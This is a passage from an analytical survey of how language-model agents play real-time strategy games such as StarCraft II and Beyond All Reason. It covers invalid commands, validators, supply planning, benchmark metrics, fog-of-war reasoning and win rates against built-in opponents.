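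Seven models from 2024 and 2025 played five levels, and their shares of valid actions were scaled so that human experts score 1. With text alone, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 0.85 and 0.87. Choosing actions at random scored 0.24. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did no better than random, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.04. A model can do much worse than random if it keeps repeating the same invalid action.

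Models produced more invalid actions on harder levels. GPT-4.1's score for valid actions fell from 0.92 on the first level to 0.75 on the fifth. Wang and colleagues suggest that harder levels have more game elements and therefore longer prompts, which make it harder for a model to stay consistent.

### Telling the model what it can do

The simplest fix is to give the model a list of legal actions. LLM-PySC2 includes one in its prompts, along with the resources each action requires. The fast model in JEV-Star can only pick from such a list, so it has little opportunity to invent an action.

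Lists work less well when an action needs a target or a position, because there are too many combinations to write out. The list for the Phoenixes included both the plain attack and the lifting beam, but omitted the fact that the plain attack would fail against workers on the ground.

The list can also mislead. At 7:26 in an LLM-PySC2 match, it lists 32 Zealots as affordable. The player has enough minerals for 32, but each Zealot needs two supply and only 13 is free, so the player can build only six.

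A harness can also report errors to the model. LLM-PySC2 adds the errors from the last step to the next prompt, and Age of LLM returns the results of the previous turn. But the models in Age of LLM start every turn afresh, and the only long-term record they receive is the diplomatic exchange between the players. A model that is told on turn 5 why a build command failed no longer has that message on turn 7.

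SC2Arena, the test environment in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, changes the description of the game instead. It combines workers doing the same routine job into one entry, such as 17 Probes in one prompt. It also lists each unit after its nearest neighbour, starting from the main base, which makes it easier to see which units are close together. The share of valid actions fell when the researchers removed this ordering.

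### Checking commands and sending them back

A validator is a program that checks a command against the rules and the current state before the harness sends it. SwarmBrain's Command Center includes a simple one, which only delays premature commands. StarEvolve, the playing system built for SC2Arena, returns faulty commands to the model with an explanation. One decision goes as follows:

1. A language model called the Planner reads the state and a list of rules, then writes orders in ordinary language, such as "Build a Barracks".
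2. The Planner's Verifier, which is also a language model, goes through the rules one at a time and returns a list of errors.
3. The Planner uses these comments to rewrite its orders.
4. The Executor turns the orders into JSON actions that name particular units and targets.
5. The Executor's Verifier checks the format, the parameters and the available resources. It sends faulty actions back with an explanation, and the Executor tries again.

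The researchers tested what each part contributes by removing parts in different combinations. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and played 60 matches per combination against the level 7 opponent.

| Verifiers | Planner | Matches won | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 55% | 48% |
| Yes | No | 40% | 51% |
| No | Yes | 37% | 19% |
| No | No | 2% | 21% |

The Verifiers more than doubled the share of valid actions, with or without the Planner. They raised the number of wins from 1 to 24 without the Planner and from 22 to 33 with it, though the error ranges for 22 and 33 overlap.

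It isn't clear how much of this comes from catching invalid commands, because removing the Verifiers also removes strategic advice. The Planner's Verifier enforces rules about strategy, such as producing the units with the strongest attack and adding Stalkers when the army has many Zealots.

Even with the Verifiers, about half of the small model's actions were invalid. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, reached 89% valid actions in the same system against the same opponent.

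Training also helped. The researchers took data from matches the system had won and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the commands that had finally passed the checks, without the rejected drafts. They selected the training examples by giving each action aₜ a score:

score(aₜ) = Σₖ γᵏ Σₘ [Vₘ(oₜ₊ₖ) − Vₘ(oₜ)], with k from 1 to 20 and γ = 0.95

Here Vₘ(o) is the value in observation o of a measure m, such as the number of mining workers, the number of army units or the total cost of everything the player owns. The score adds up how much these measures grow over the next 20 steps, about 30 seconds of play, and gives more weight to growth that comes sooner. An action scores well if the economy or army gets stronger after it, whether or not the action was the cause.

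After this training, 85% of the small model's actions were valid and it won 73% of its matches at level 7. It used about 1,400 tokens (word fragments) per decision, down from about 2,300. When the researchers trained it on all the winning matches without selecting by score, only 51% of its actions were valid and it won 42% of its matches. Most of the improvement in validity therefore depended on choosing good examples.

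### Valid commands can still be bad

The StarEvolve results also show that the share of valid actions can be a poor measure of how well a system plays. Without the Verifiers, about a fifth of the system's actions were valid whether or not it had a Planner, but it won 22 matches with the Planner and only one without it. The Planner must have improved the choice or timing of valid actions.

In TowerMind, adding a screenshot to the text made the three commercial models play better but give more invalid commands. GPT-4.1's share of valid actions fell from 0.86 to 0.75 of the experts' level, while its game score rose from 0.33 to 0.42. An agent that attempts more actions may give more invalid commands and still achieve more.

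Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would waste gold on towers that were legal to build but useless. On the first two levels, they placed some building sites so far from the roads that a tower there could never hit an enemy. The models consistently built on these sites, although the prompt contained everything needed to work out that the towers would be useless.

Something similar happened in the LLM-PySC2 match with the misleading list. The player already had 20 Zealots, no other soldiers and more than 3,000 unspent minerals. Besides Zealots, the list offered Stalkers, Adepts and Sentries. The model ordered a Pylon and two more Zealots, and the game could execute all of these orders.

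A validator could include rules against such choices, as StarEvolve's does, but then it needs good strategic rules as well as correct game data. The rules can be wrong for the situation. At 4:18 in a match, one of StarEvolve's printed prompts for a Protoss player includes a warning of a fierce attack at 3:00 and advice to make units such as Marauders by 2:30. Both times have already passed, and only Terran players can make Marauders.

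### When the harness guesses

Some harnesses correct faulty commands automatically. TextStarCraft II substitutes the most similar permitted command, which works well for spelling mistakes. It is riskier when no permitted command does what the model described, because the one with the closest wording may do something different.

SwarmBrain's opening orders include both a harmless correction and a doubtful one. If a Drone has to build an Extractor at A2, it makes little difference which Drone goes. Order 14, however, sends Zerglings to scout "the opponent's expansions", meaning any bases beyond the first. The order has no map label, so the script searches for words such as "opponent" and fills in B1, which is the opponent's main base. The Zerglings go there instead of to the expansions, which may remain unseen even though the log lists the scouting order as completed.

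Delaying a command can also change its effect. An order for flying units may make sense when the planner writes it but be a poor use of money several minutes later, when the player has the building they require. A harness that keeps such orders needs a way to cancel them.

Correcting an invalid command doesn't improve the decision behind it. For the two Zealots, Li and colleagues give the command the agent should have sent if it wanted to attack the Sentry, with a Zealot's tag in the first slot. A script could make that change, but the Zealots would then charge at a target behind nine Stalkers, when the sensible order was to retreat. Returning the command with an error message would give the model a chance to choose again, but the Stalkers would be firing in the meantime.

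## Supply limits, resources and build order

A player can't fix a supply block immediately, because a Pylon takes 18 seconds to build. To avoid the block, the player has to order the Pylon while there is still supply to spare, which requires predicting how much supply new units will use while the Pylon is being built.

### When to order a Pylon

Suppose production uses r supply per second, a Pylon takes b seconds to build, and the model makes its next decision in L seconds of game time. If the model orders a Pylon now, the Pylon will be ready in b seconds. If the model leaves it to the next decision, the Pylon will be ready in b + L seconds, and production will need r(b + L) supply before then. Waiting is safe only if the player has at least that much free, so the rule is:

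order a Pylon now if free supply < r(b + L)

Free supply has to include the capacity of any Pylon already under construction. Otherwise the number will still look low at the next decision, and the model will order a second Pylon for the same shortage.

Take four Gateways making Zealots without a break and one Nexus making Probes. A Zealot uses 2 supply and takes about 27 seconds, and a Probe uses 1 supply and takes 12 seconds:

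r = 4 × 2/27 + 1/12 ≈ 0.38

An upgrade called Warp Gate speeds up the Gateways and raises r to about 0.68. With an 18-second Pylon, the model should order when free supply falls below these values:

| Time until the next decision (L) | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 7 | 12 |
| 10 seconds | 11 | 19 |
| 60 seconds | 30 | 53 |

These numbers depend on the version of the game. For patch 5.0.16, Blizzard lists a Zealot at 16 seconds after the upgrade and calls this a 40% cut, which implies about 27 seconds before it. According to Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16b Hotfix Patch Notes*, the hotfix then raised the cut to 50%, or 13.5 seconds. The times for Probes and Pylons fit an older build order on the website Spawning Tool, where Probes start at 0:00, 0:12 and 0:24, and a Pylon started at 0:17 allows a Gateway at 0:36. The values in the second column may become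 outdated, because Blizzard was testing a patch in October that undoes most of the year's changes, according to Kicevski (2026) in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed*.

If the model makes a decision every 60 seconds, production before the upgrade uses about 23 supply between decisions. One Pylon adds 8, so the model would have to order three at once. The rule also assumes supply is used at a steady rate, but four Gateways that start their Zealots at the same moment need 8 supply immediately, so a safe threshold is a little higher than the rule gives.

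A short script could apply the rule, since all its inputs come from the game data or the current state. Some harnesses put a fixed number in the prompt instead. LLM-PySC2 tells the model to build a Pylon when less than 10 supply is left and no other Pylon is under construction. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) sets the threshold at 4 and also allows only one Pylon under construction at a time.

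With four Gateways, 4 supply lasts between ten and eleven seconds, so even a model that reacts at once will be supply blocked for seven or eight seconds. A threshold of 10 is enough if the next decision comes within about eight seconds, but it is far too high at the start of a match, when a single Nexus making Probes needs a threshold of only 1.5. Later, with a limit of one Pylon at a time, Pylons can add at most 8 supply every 18 seconds, or 0.44 per second, which is less than four upgraded Gateways use.

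### What the supply metrics measure

Ma and colleagues measured supply blocks in TextStarCraft II with a figure they call the Population Block Ratio (PBR):

PBR = time at the supply cap / length of the match

They count only up to the moment when the player first reaches the maximum of 200 supply. Over the same period, their Average Population Utilization (APU) gives the average share of available supply in use. They read a low PBR and a high APU as signs of good planning. These are the results against the level 5 opponent:

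| Model | Wins out of 20 | PBR | APU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 | 0.034 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11 | 0.078 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 9 | 0.042 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 1.8B, fine-tuned | 8 | 0.038 | 0.75 |
| Gemini Pro | 5 | 0.032 | 0.66 |
| GLM-4 | 4 | 0.033 | 0.66 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.66 |
| ChatGLM3 6B, fine-tuned | 3 | 0.053 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1 | 0.047 | 0.58 |

Claude 2.1 spent the least time at the supply cap, so PBR alone would rank it as the best planner in the table, but it won three matches. GPT-3.5 spent the most time at the cap and won 11.

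This is probably because a slow economy rarely reaches the supply cap. The 8 supply from a Pylon lasts 96 seconds for a player who makes only Probes from one Nexus, but 21 seconds for a player who also keeps four Gateways busy. Ordering a Pylon twenty seconds late therefore blocks the second player's production but may not affect the first player's. A model that trained no units would have a perfect PBR of zero. PBR is informative only when comparing players with similar production, and GPT-4's result shows that a model can win often without spending much time at the cap.

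APU matches the results better. The four models above 0.7 won between 8 and 12 matches, and the other five won between 1 and 5. APU also separated good training examples from poor ones, even among wins. The best small models were trained on the quarter of wins with the highest APU, while those trained on the lowest quarter won only 29 of 100 matches. But APU is also flawed, because a player stuck at the cap uses 100% of the available supply and gets the highest possible score.

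A third metric, the Resource Utilization Ratio, is hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues define it as the minerals and gas used divided by the length of the match, so a higher value should mean more spending, but they read it as a sign of unused resources. The published values, from 3,131 to 30,356, also seem too high to be spending rates. In the match state that Zhang and colleagues print, a player with 26 workers collects about 1,600 resources per minute, roughly a nineteenth of the highest value. The values might be unspent resources added up over time, but Ma and colleagues don't define them that way.

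### Spare supply, unspent money and late buildings

Models also build too much supply. LLM-PySC2 gives the example of a model with 49 spare supply, and attributes the surplus to the model not knowing how much a player needs. A surplus of that size takes about six Pylons, which cost 600 minerals, as much as four Gateways.

The longer a model goes between decisions, the more spare supply it needs, and the less excessive a surplus of 49 is. The four unupgraded Gateways and one Nexus would take more than two minutes to use that much. A model that decides every ten seconds needs only 11 in reserve, but one that decides once a minute needs 30, or 53 after the Gateways are upgraded. A large surplus can make sense for a slow model, though there is no sign that this model built its surplus for that reason.

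Extra supply doesn't help when something else limits production. In the LLM-PySC2 match with 20 Zealots and 3,230 unspent minerals, the player had only three Gateways and two Nexuses. The model called its 13 free supply "quite low" and ordered a Pylon, which was reasonable. But making Zealots and Probes nonstop in those five buildings would have used less than 1,200 minerals per minute, so the savings would have lasted nearly three minutes even with no new income. The player needed more Gateways, but the model didn't order any, although they were on the list of available actions and cost 150 minerals each.

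In the TextStarCraft II match with seven Void Rays, the player had 3,005 minerals, 4,872 gas and 33 free supply. The model described the economy as stable, with a good balance of minerals and gas. At the prices in LLM-PySC2, 16 Stalkers would have fit within the free supply and cost 2,000 minerals and 800 gas. Only two of the model's five orders were for units. When the number of orders per round is fixed, an economy of this size can bring in resources faster than the model can spend them.

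Late buildings cause a different kind of stall. In another LLM-PySC2 match, the Cybernetics Core was not ready until after 5:40. Li and colleagues note that players usually build it before 3:00, because most Protoss units require it.

Prerequisites need the same kind of forecast as supply. If a unit requires a chain of buildings with construction times b₁, b₂ and so on, and the player wants to order the unit at time T, the first building must start by

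T − Σ(bᵢ + L)

in the worst case. Each building may finish just after a decision, and the model then takes up to L seconds to order the next one. An Immortal requires three buildings in a row. With ten seconds between decisions, these waits can add 30 seconds, and with a minute between decisions they can add three minutes. A harness that holds premature orders until they become possible, as SwarmBrain's does, avoids the waits.

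### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model might forget a Pylon or a Cybernetics Core because it doesn't know the rules, or because it fails to act on rules it does know. Ma and colleagues found some evidence of missing knowledge when they questioned the 2023 models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about StarCraft II. Both understood the basics reasonably well but had trouble with the tech tree and supply.

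The LLM-PySC2 match with 20 Zealots supports the other explanation. The harness's standard rules for the Developer call for another Nexus whenever the player has more than 400 minerals. They also list a few buildings to complete as quickly as possible, including a Twilight Council, which unlocks upgrades. The player had enough minerals for eight Nexuses but no Twilight Council, and could afford both buildings. The model ordered neither, even though its prompt included these rules.

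*Hierarchical Expert Prompt* addresses both problems with two additions to the prompt for GPT-3.5 in TextStarCraft II. The first describes two tactics, with their key buildings, research, units and timings. The model should start with Zealots and Stalkers, then switch after about six minutes to Carriers, which are large, expensive warships. The second sets priorities. For example, the model should have a second Nexus when it has more than 16 workers and a third when it has more than 32. If a required Nexus is missing, the model may order only that Nexus, Probes and Pylons until the next decision. This keeps smaller purchases from using up the 400 minerals needed for the Nexus.

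With these additions, GPT-3.5 won all 12 matches at level 4, nine of 12 at both level 5 and level 6, and three of 12 at level 7. Li and colleagues report that the earlier method won none of its 12 matches at level 6, but Ma and colleagues' own table implies at least one win. The improvement is large by either count. In the level 6 matches that Li and colleagues analysed, GPT-3.5 collected 20% more minerals in the first five minutes with the new prompt. Between 400 and 600 seconds, the earlier method struggled to increase its supply, while the new one kept adding Pylons.

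They then removed each addition in turn and played three matches per version at level 6. Without the tactics, the model collected plenty of gas but never built up a force of Carriers. Without the priorities, it didn't have enough gas for them. Both versions lost all three matches. A version with a true win rate of 75% would do that less than 2% of the time, so both additions probably matter.

The two results don't cleanly separate missing knowledge from a failure to apply it, because the priorities also contain facts, such as how many bases a given number of workers needs. The prompt also leaves little of the strategy to the model, and even forbids an attack until the army takes up 110 supply and the player is using 190 in total. The wins at level 7 therefore show that GPT-3.5 could follow a detailed expert plan, which is a much smaller achievement than working one out.

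### Predicting the result of an order

StarWM, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, takes another approach. It is a world model, a program that predicts what the player will see after carrying out a proposed set of orders. One decision has three steps:

1. The playing model reads the observation oₜ and proposes orders: a = π(oₜ).
2. StarWM predicts the observation five seconds later: ôₜ₊₅ = M(oₜ, a).
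3. The playing model reads oₜ, a and ôₜ₊₅ together, then keeps its orders or changes them.

In one example, the playing model proposes building a Supply Depot, the Terran equivalent of a Pylon. StarWM predicts that in five seconds the player will have only 50 minerals and a depot that is 23% complete, with 18 supply still unused. The playing model then trains a worker instead of building the depot.

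To train StarWM, Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 matches between a scripted player and the built-in opponent, half at level 6 and half at level 7. All were Terran against Terran on the same map. They split 80 of the matches into 50,407 training examples, each with an observation, the orders that followed and the observation five seconds later. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on these examples.

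StarWM became good at predicting the player's own side. Its average error for minerals was 0.19, as a fraction of the mean of the predicted and actual amounts, compared with 0.49 for copying the current amount. It predicted the progress of construction and training to within half a percentage point, compared with about 25 points for copying.

Qwen3-32B, a larger model without this training, did no better on most measures than simply assuming no change. Its error for the supply cap was 0.20, ten times the error from that assumption. It could name a sensible order but predicted poorly how supply would change over the next five seconds.

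Zhang and colleagues then used untrained Qwen3 models as players, with and without StarWM. Each combination played 20 matches in paused play. The table shows wins and the share of match time spent in a supply block.

| Opponent | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with StarWM | Qwen3-32B alone | Qwen3-32B with StarWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 0 wins, 64% | 2 wins, 5% | 4 wins, 25% | 10 wins, 6% |
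| Level 6 | 1 win, 58% | 2 wins, 11% | 5 wins, 21% | 8 wins, 6% |
| Level 7 | 0 wins, 59% | 4 wins, 6% | 4 wins, 16% | 10 wins, 5% |

With StarWM, the larger model's wins across the three levels rose from 13 in 60 matches to 28, and the smaller model's rose from 1 to 8. At level 7, the smaller model's spending rose from 33% to 83% of the resources it collected, and its share of valid actions rose from 25% to 82%. Some of the increase in valid actions probably came from the shorter supply blocks, since an order to train a unit during a block is invalid.

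Much of the benefit came from having the model review its own orders. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B do this at level 7 without any prediction, time in a supply block fell from 58.7% to 9.2%. Adding StarWM reduced it to 5.5%. The small model evidently had most of the knowledge it needed to avoid blocks but didn't use it on the first attempt.

With review alone, the smaller model won one match in 20, compared with four when it also had StarWM's predictions, a difference that could easily be luck. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this comparison with the larger model, so it is unclear how much of its improvement depends on the predictions. When reviewing with StarWM, the larger model most often added an order for a Supply Depot.

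A five-second forecast is also too short to reveal a coming supply block in time, because the depot in the example would take more than 20 seconds to finish. The playing model therefore still has to plan further ahead than StarWM predicts. A version with a ten-second forecast was less accurate, though still better than copying for most of the player's own side.

The scripted player that produced the training data won 56% of its matches at level 6 and 60% at level 7. Qwen3-32B with StarWM won 40% and 50% on the same map with the same race. The samples are too small to show that the script is better, but they provide no evidence that the language models played better than ordinary scripted rules.

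StarWM predicted the enemy's positions much less accurately than the player's own. To score the predictions, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the predicted units and buildings would have to move to match the real ones, with a penalty for any that were missing or invented. For the player's own side, StarWM's error was 3.46, compared with 8.37 for copying the current positions. For the enemy side, it was 18.09, worse than the 16.13 for copying. Giving StarWM two earlier observations reduced the enemy error only to 17.87.

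In one printed example, the player's units advance into the fog of war, and StarWM predicts enemy units in an area where the player later sees none. The score counts these predictions as mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that StarWM has learned that defenders are likely near enemy territory. A player deciding whether to advance may find the probability of meeting defenders more useful than a single guess at their positions.

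## Plans that ignore what the enemy hides

A player can see a supply block coming from their own supply count, but the fog of war hides the enemy's army, buildings and savings. The player has to estimate these from what scouts see and from what they look for but don't find. StarWM predicted enemy positions far less accurately than the player's own positions.

### Updating a belief

In the notation of the POMDP, a player with belief b takes action a and then makes observation o. The new belief is:

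b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum is the predicted belief, which updates the old probabilities for whatever the enemy may have done in the meantime. O is the likelihood, the probability of observing o if the true state is s′. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the player divides each product by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three minutes into a match there is a 70% chance the enemy is building a second base and a 30% chance it is preparing an early attack from a single base. A scout reaches the usual place for a second base and finds nothing. This would happen 10% of the time if the enemy were expanding, since it might be late or have picked another spot, and 95% of the time if it were preparing an attack.

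| | Enemy is expanding | Enemy will attack early |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted belief | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of finding no second base | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.070 | 0.285 |
| New belief | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The empty spot raises the probability of an early attack from 30% to 80%.

Now suppose that defensive buildings give the player a 50% chance of winning against either plan. Without them, the chance is 70% against an expanding enemy and 20% against an early attack. Defences are worth building if the probability of an attack is above 40%. A player who doesn't scout should therefore skip them, and wins 55% of the time. A player who scouts, and builds defences only after finding no second base, wins 62% of the time, minus however much sending the scout lowers the chance of winning.

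### Four errors

A model can go wrong at several points in this calculation. The published logs contain few clear cases of such errors, partly because researchers tend to print decisions that show a method working.

A player who treats the unseen as absent can misjudge the enemy's plans. Without scouting, the player will see no second enemy base whether or not the enemy plans to attack, so the estimated probability of an attack should stay at 30%. Raising it to 80% would be a mistake, and concluding that the enemy has no army because none is in view would be a worse one.

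This error is easy to make when a text observation lists only visible enemies. In TextStarCraft II, the enemy section covers visible units and buildings, but the printed reports label the total as the number of enemy units. At 15:27 in the match with seven Void Rays, the list includes 15 Roaches and six Hydralisks, which are Zerg units that shoot from a distance. The only enemy buildings listed are two Hatcheries, an Extractor and a Spawning Pool, the basic building for Zerg soldiers. The list doesn't include a Roach Warren or a Hydralisk Den, although the Zerg player needed both to make those units. The report also doesn't show which parts of the map the player has looked at, so an empty location and an unscouted one look the same.

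Neither Ma and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues print a decision that clearly ignores what the enemy hides. In the TextStarCraft II decision at 0:46, the model correctly sent a Probe to scout.

A planner that relies on old sightings is in effect skipping the prediction step. Suppose that each minute, 30% of enemies who are preparing an attack switch to expanding, and 10% of those who are expanding switch to preparing an attack. Without new scouting, the 80% probability of an attack falls to 58% after one minute, 45% after two and 37% after three, by which point the defences are no longer worth building.

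Lists of visible enemies also contribute to this error. When a tank drives into the fog, it disappears from the list, and the model has its last known position only if the harness kept the earlier report. Kim and colleagues' harness, RTSGameAgent, records when an enemy unit appears, advances or drops out of sight, and stores sightings with their times.

Recording the time of each sighting doesn't guarantee that the model will discount old information. In the printed example that comes closest to showing a failure to do so, the memory contains sightings of two types of enemy vehicle together at 5:09 and 17:26. The model concludes that the pair "continues to be the standard raid unit". Two sightings twelve minutes apart are weak evidence of a habit, but the example doesn't show that the conclusion led to a bad order.

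A harness can also drop an old sighting that still matters. The same memory includes an enemy base seen at 2:59. A prompt from 19:24, apparently in the same match, has five entries from memory and a list of visible enemies, but the base is in neither. The model sends its main force towards a smaller enemy outpost, which is a reasonable target, but the prompt wouldn't help it find the base later.

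**Not sending scouts.** In the example, scouting adds about seven percentage points to the chance of winning. The best evidence that language models see too little of the map comes from Kim and colleagues. In duels against the middle level of built-in opponent, their agent had a vision share of 0.33, where 0.5 would be equal, so on average it saw about half as much of the map as its opponent. Its shares were higher for resources gathered (0.39) and army strength (0.44). The vision share doesn't show how often the model failed to send scouts, because a player can also have poor vision when it holds less territory or its scouts die.

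Without images, the vision share fell to 0.20, and the win rate fell from 0.43 to 0.20. With 30 matches per version, some of the drop in wins could be luck.

The TextStarCraft II logs have no clear example of the model failing to scout. At 3:44 in one match, the model advised watching the enemy's expansion and unit production, but none of its five orders sent a scout. But several enemy buildings were in view, so a scout was probably already there. In SwarmBrain, the model ordered a scouting trip to the enemy's expansions, but a script sent the Zerglings to the main base instead.

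Scouting doesn't help a player who doesn't change the plan in response. A player who scouts but never builds defences wins 55% of the time, as often as one who doesn't scout. The closest logged example of this failure comes from 4:25 in a TextStarCraft II match. The model has four Zealots and sees a Hatchery, an Extractor and a Spawning Pool. It notes that the enemy could start producing units, suggests a defensive strategy and recommends more Zealots. But it then orders a Probe, a Gateway, a new base, a Robotics Facility and a speed boost for the Nexus instead.

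This is a weak case. Almost every Zerg player builds a Spawning Pool, so seeing one barely changes the probability of an early attack. The Gateway would also help with defence later. But the model didn't order the Zealots it had just recommended.

### The Roach Warren

Other decisions in the same experiments did follow from the evidence. In the match where the model prepared for an early Roach attack, the visible enemy buildings included a Hatchery, an Extractor, a Spawning Pool and a Roach Warren. The model ordered a Photon Cannon, which shoots at attackers, and a Shield Battery, which restores the shields of nearby units and buildings.

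The Roach Warren was the informative building, because a Zerg player needs one only for Roaches, while almost any plan requires a Spawning Pool. From the Warren, the model inferred an army it couldn't see and chose a suitable order. It also suggested scouting the enemy base. The published extract shows only the two defensive orders, so it is unclear whether the model sent a scout.

The model also responded to enemy units it had seen. At 9:00 in another example, it saw Roaches, Hydralisks and Swarm Hosts, all ground units, and ordered research for Psionic Storm, which damages groups of units. At 13:28 in a third, it saw Brood Lords, which fly and attack ground units, and ordered a Phoenix, a Void Ray and a Stalker, which can all shoot at aircraft, along with a Colossus, which can't. The four units need 14 supply, but the player had only 7 free, so even a good response to the enemy could run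 into a supply block.

Ma and colleagues present these decisions as more rational than AlphaStar's, but a few hand-picked scenes aren't enough for a general comparison. AlphaStar was also by far the stronger player. The scenes do show that a 2023 language model could draw a correct inference from a scouted building, but they don't show how often it did so or how often it missed similar evidence, and Ma and colleagues don't report either figure.

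### RTSGameBench

Kim and colleagues' RTSGameBench measures how often newer models win under fog of war. It uses the game Beyond All Reason, which has 554 kinds of units and buildings, compared with 96 in StarCraft II, and allows each player up to 2,000 units. Players collect metal and energy continuously. The game engine handles much of the detailed control of units, including choosing their routes and their targets within range.

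In full matches, the game normally pauses once per minute of game time so the model can choose its next actions. The model receives an overview map, up to four close-up images, and text about its economy, its own units and the enemies in view. Fog limits both the images and the text. The model then chooses which buildings and units to produce and where to move its units on a grid that runs from 0 to 100 in each direction.

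RTSGameAgent lets the model sort its combat units into groups and write a short conditional plan for each. For example, a group can advance to one position, continue to another when it has nothing left to do, and retreat if its average health falls below half.

Kim and colleagues ran each setting 30 times with models and 10 times with humans, who used the same interface and received the same observations. The opponents were the game's built-in AI at the Easy, Normal and Hard difficulty levels (1, 2 and 3). Everyone in the full matches played the same faction, and each type of match had one fixed map. The best model was Gemini 3.7 Flash, playing through RTSGameAgent. The table shows win rates at each level for the full matches and three of the five mini-games.

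| Test | Fog | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | Yes | 1.00, 0.43, 0.30 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Two against two | Yes | 0.83, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Three against four | Yes | 0.17, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.80 |
| Four players, each alone | Yes | 0.20, 0.07, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70 |
| Reach production targets in ten minutes | Yes | 0.93, 0.67, 0.20 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.60 |
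| Defend several buildings for 30 seconds | No | 0.93, 0.60, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.60 |
| Fight beside an ally for 30 seconds | No | 1.00, 0.40, 0.13 or 0.23 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.70 |

Kim and colleagues give both 0.13 and 0.23 for the last result in the model column.

Humans won all 30 of their duels under the same fog of war, so the observations contained enough information to win. The models either didn't extract that information or didn't act on it well. With ten matches per setting, the human win rates are imprecise, but the gap between humans and models in duels at levels 2 and 3 is far too large to be luck.

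The other seven models did worse in duels. At level 1, their win rates ranged from 20% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 73% (Grok 4.6). At level 3, only GLM-5.3 Flash won any matches (10%). A model that lost all 30 matches could still have a true win rate of up to about 8%.

The harness mattered as much as the model. Kim and colleagues adapted three StarCraft II systems to Beyond All Reason and ran them with Gemini 3.7 Flash. At level 1, Chain of Summarization won 17% of duels, LLM-PySC2 won 43% and SwarmBrain won 80%, while RTSGameAgent won 100%. The adaptations changed parts of the original systems. For instance, Chain of Summarization had a script that launched its first attack only after 20 minutes.

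Kim and colleagues did not test any version of Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so it is unknown how much of the gap to humans the strongest current models would close.

### Hidden information or planning

Two further mini-games help separate the effect of fog from the difficulty of planning. In the fortified base assault, the player has ten minutes to destroy a storage building inside an enemy base, and fog hides the defences until the player scouts them. In the wave defence, the player's commander has to survive 30 seconds of attacks from several directions. This game has no fog, and the model knows in advance which units each wave will contain.

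| Model | Base assault with fog | Announced waves without fog |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.90, 0.47, 0.20 | 0.77, 0.43, 0.13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.00, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.23, 0.10, 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1.00, 0.37, 0.40 | 0.27, 0.00, 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.90, 0.37, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.00 | 0.23, 0.10, 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.87, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.03, 0.00, 0.00 |
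| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.83, 0.03, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.03, 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.83, 0.40, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Humans | 1.00, 1.00, 0.70 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 |

None of the eight models did better against the announced waves at any level, which suggests that fog was not the main obstacle. Gemini 3.7 Flash won slightly fewer games against the announced waves than under fog (23 versus 27 at level 1, 13 versus 14 at level 2, and 4 versus 6 at level 3), but these differences are small enough to be luck. The other seven models did far worse against the announced waves at level 1.

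The mini-games differ in more than fog, however, since one is an attack and the other a defence. The assault pauses for a decision every minute and the defence every three seconds. Each allows about ten scheduled decisions, but in the defence these span only 30 seconds, which leaves little time to build anything in response to the announcement. Higher levels of the assault double and then triple the strength of the enemy base, while higher levels of the defence add directions of attack as well as stronger waves. Humans also did slightly worse in the defence, so it may simply be harder.

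The announcement may also help less than it seems because the reference text that the models receive describes only the units of one faction, Armada. The enemy can be a second faction, Cortex, and a model facing Cortex waves would have to know from its training what the announced units do.

The base assault is also an imperfect test of reasoning about hidden forces, because it depends on other skills too. Five experienced RTS players rated how much each mini-game depends on various skills, from 1 to 5. They gave the assault 4.2 for inferring the enemy's forces and strategy, and between 3.0 and 3.2 for managing resources, for positioning and timing, and for planning against the enemy's future actions. A model might win at level 1 by building a large army and attacking, without learning much about the defences.

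The comparison therefore gives good evidence that models struggle even when they know what is coming. Kim and colleagues suggest that Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash are at least as good as Gemini 3.7 Flash at managing an economy and scouting, but worse at handling their forces as a fight develops. The results can't show how many matches a model loses because of fog, since that would require running the same scenario with and without fog and keeping everything else the same. Kim and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

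### Explicit models of the opponent

One possible remedy is to have the language model build an explicit description of how the opponent makes decisions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, do this with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from possible causes to their effects. The graph starts with an arrow from each thing the player can observe to the opponent's action. The system then repeats these steps each round:

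1. After the opponent acts, the language model writes an explanation of what the opponent may have believed or wanted.
2. Another call to a language model turns the explanation into intermediate points in the graph, such as a belief that leads to the action.
3. The system merges points that mean the same thing, counts how often each recurs and keeps the most frequent ones.
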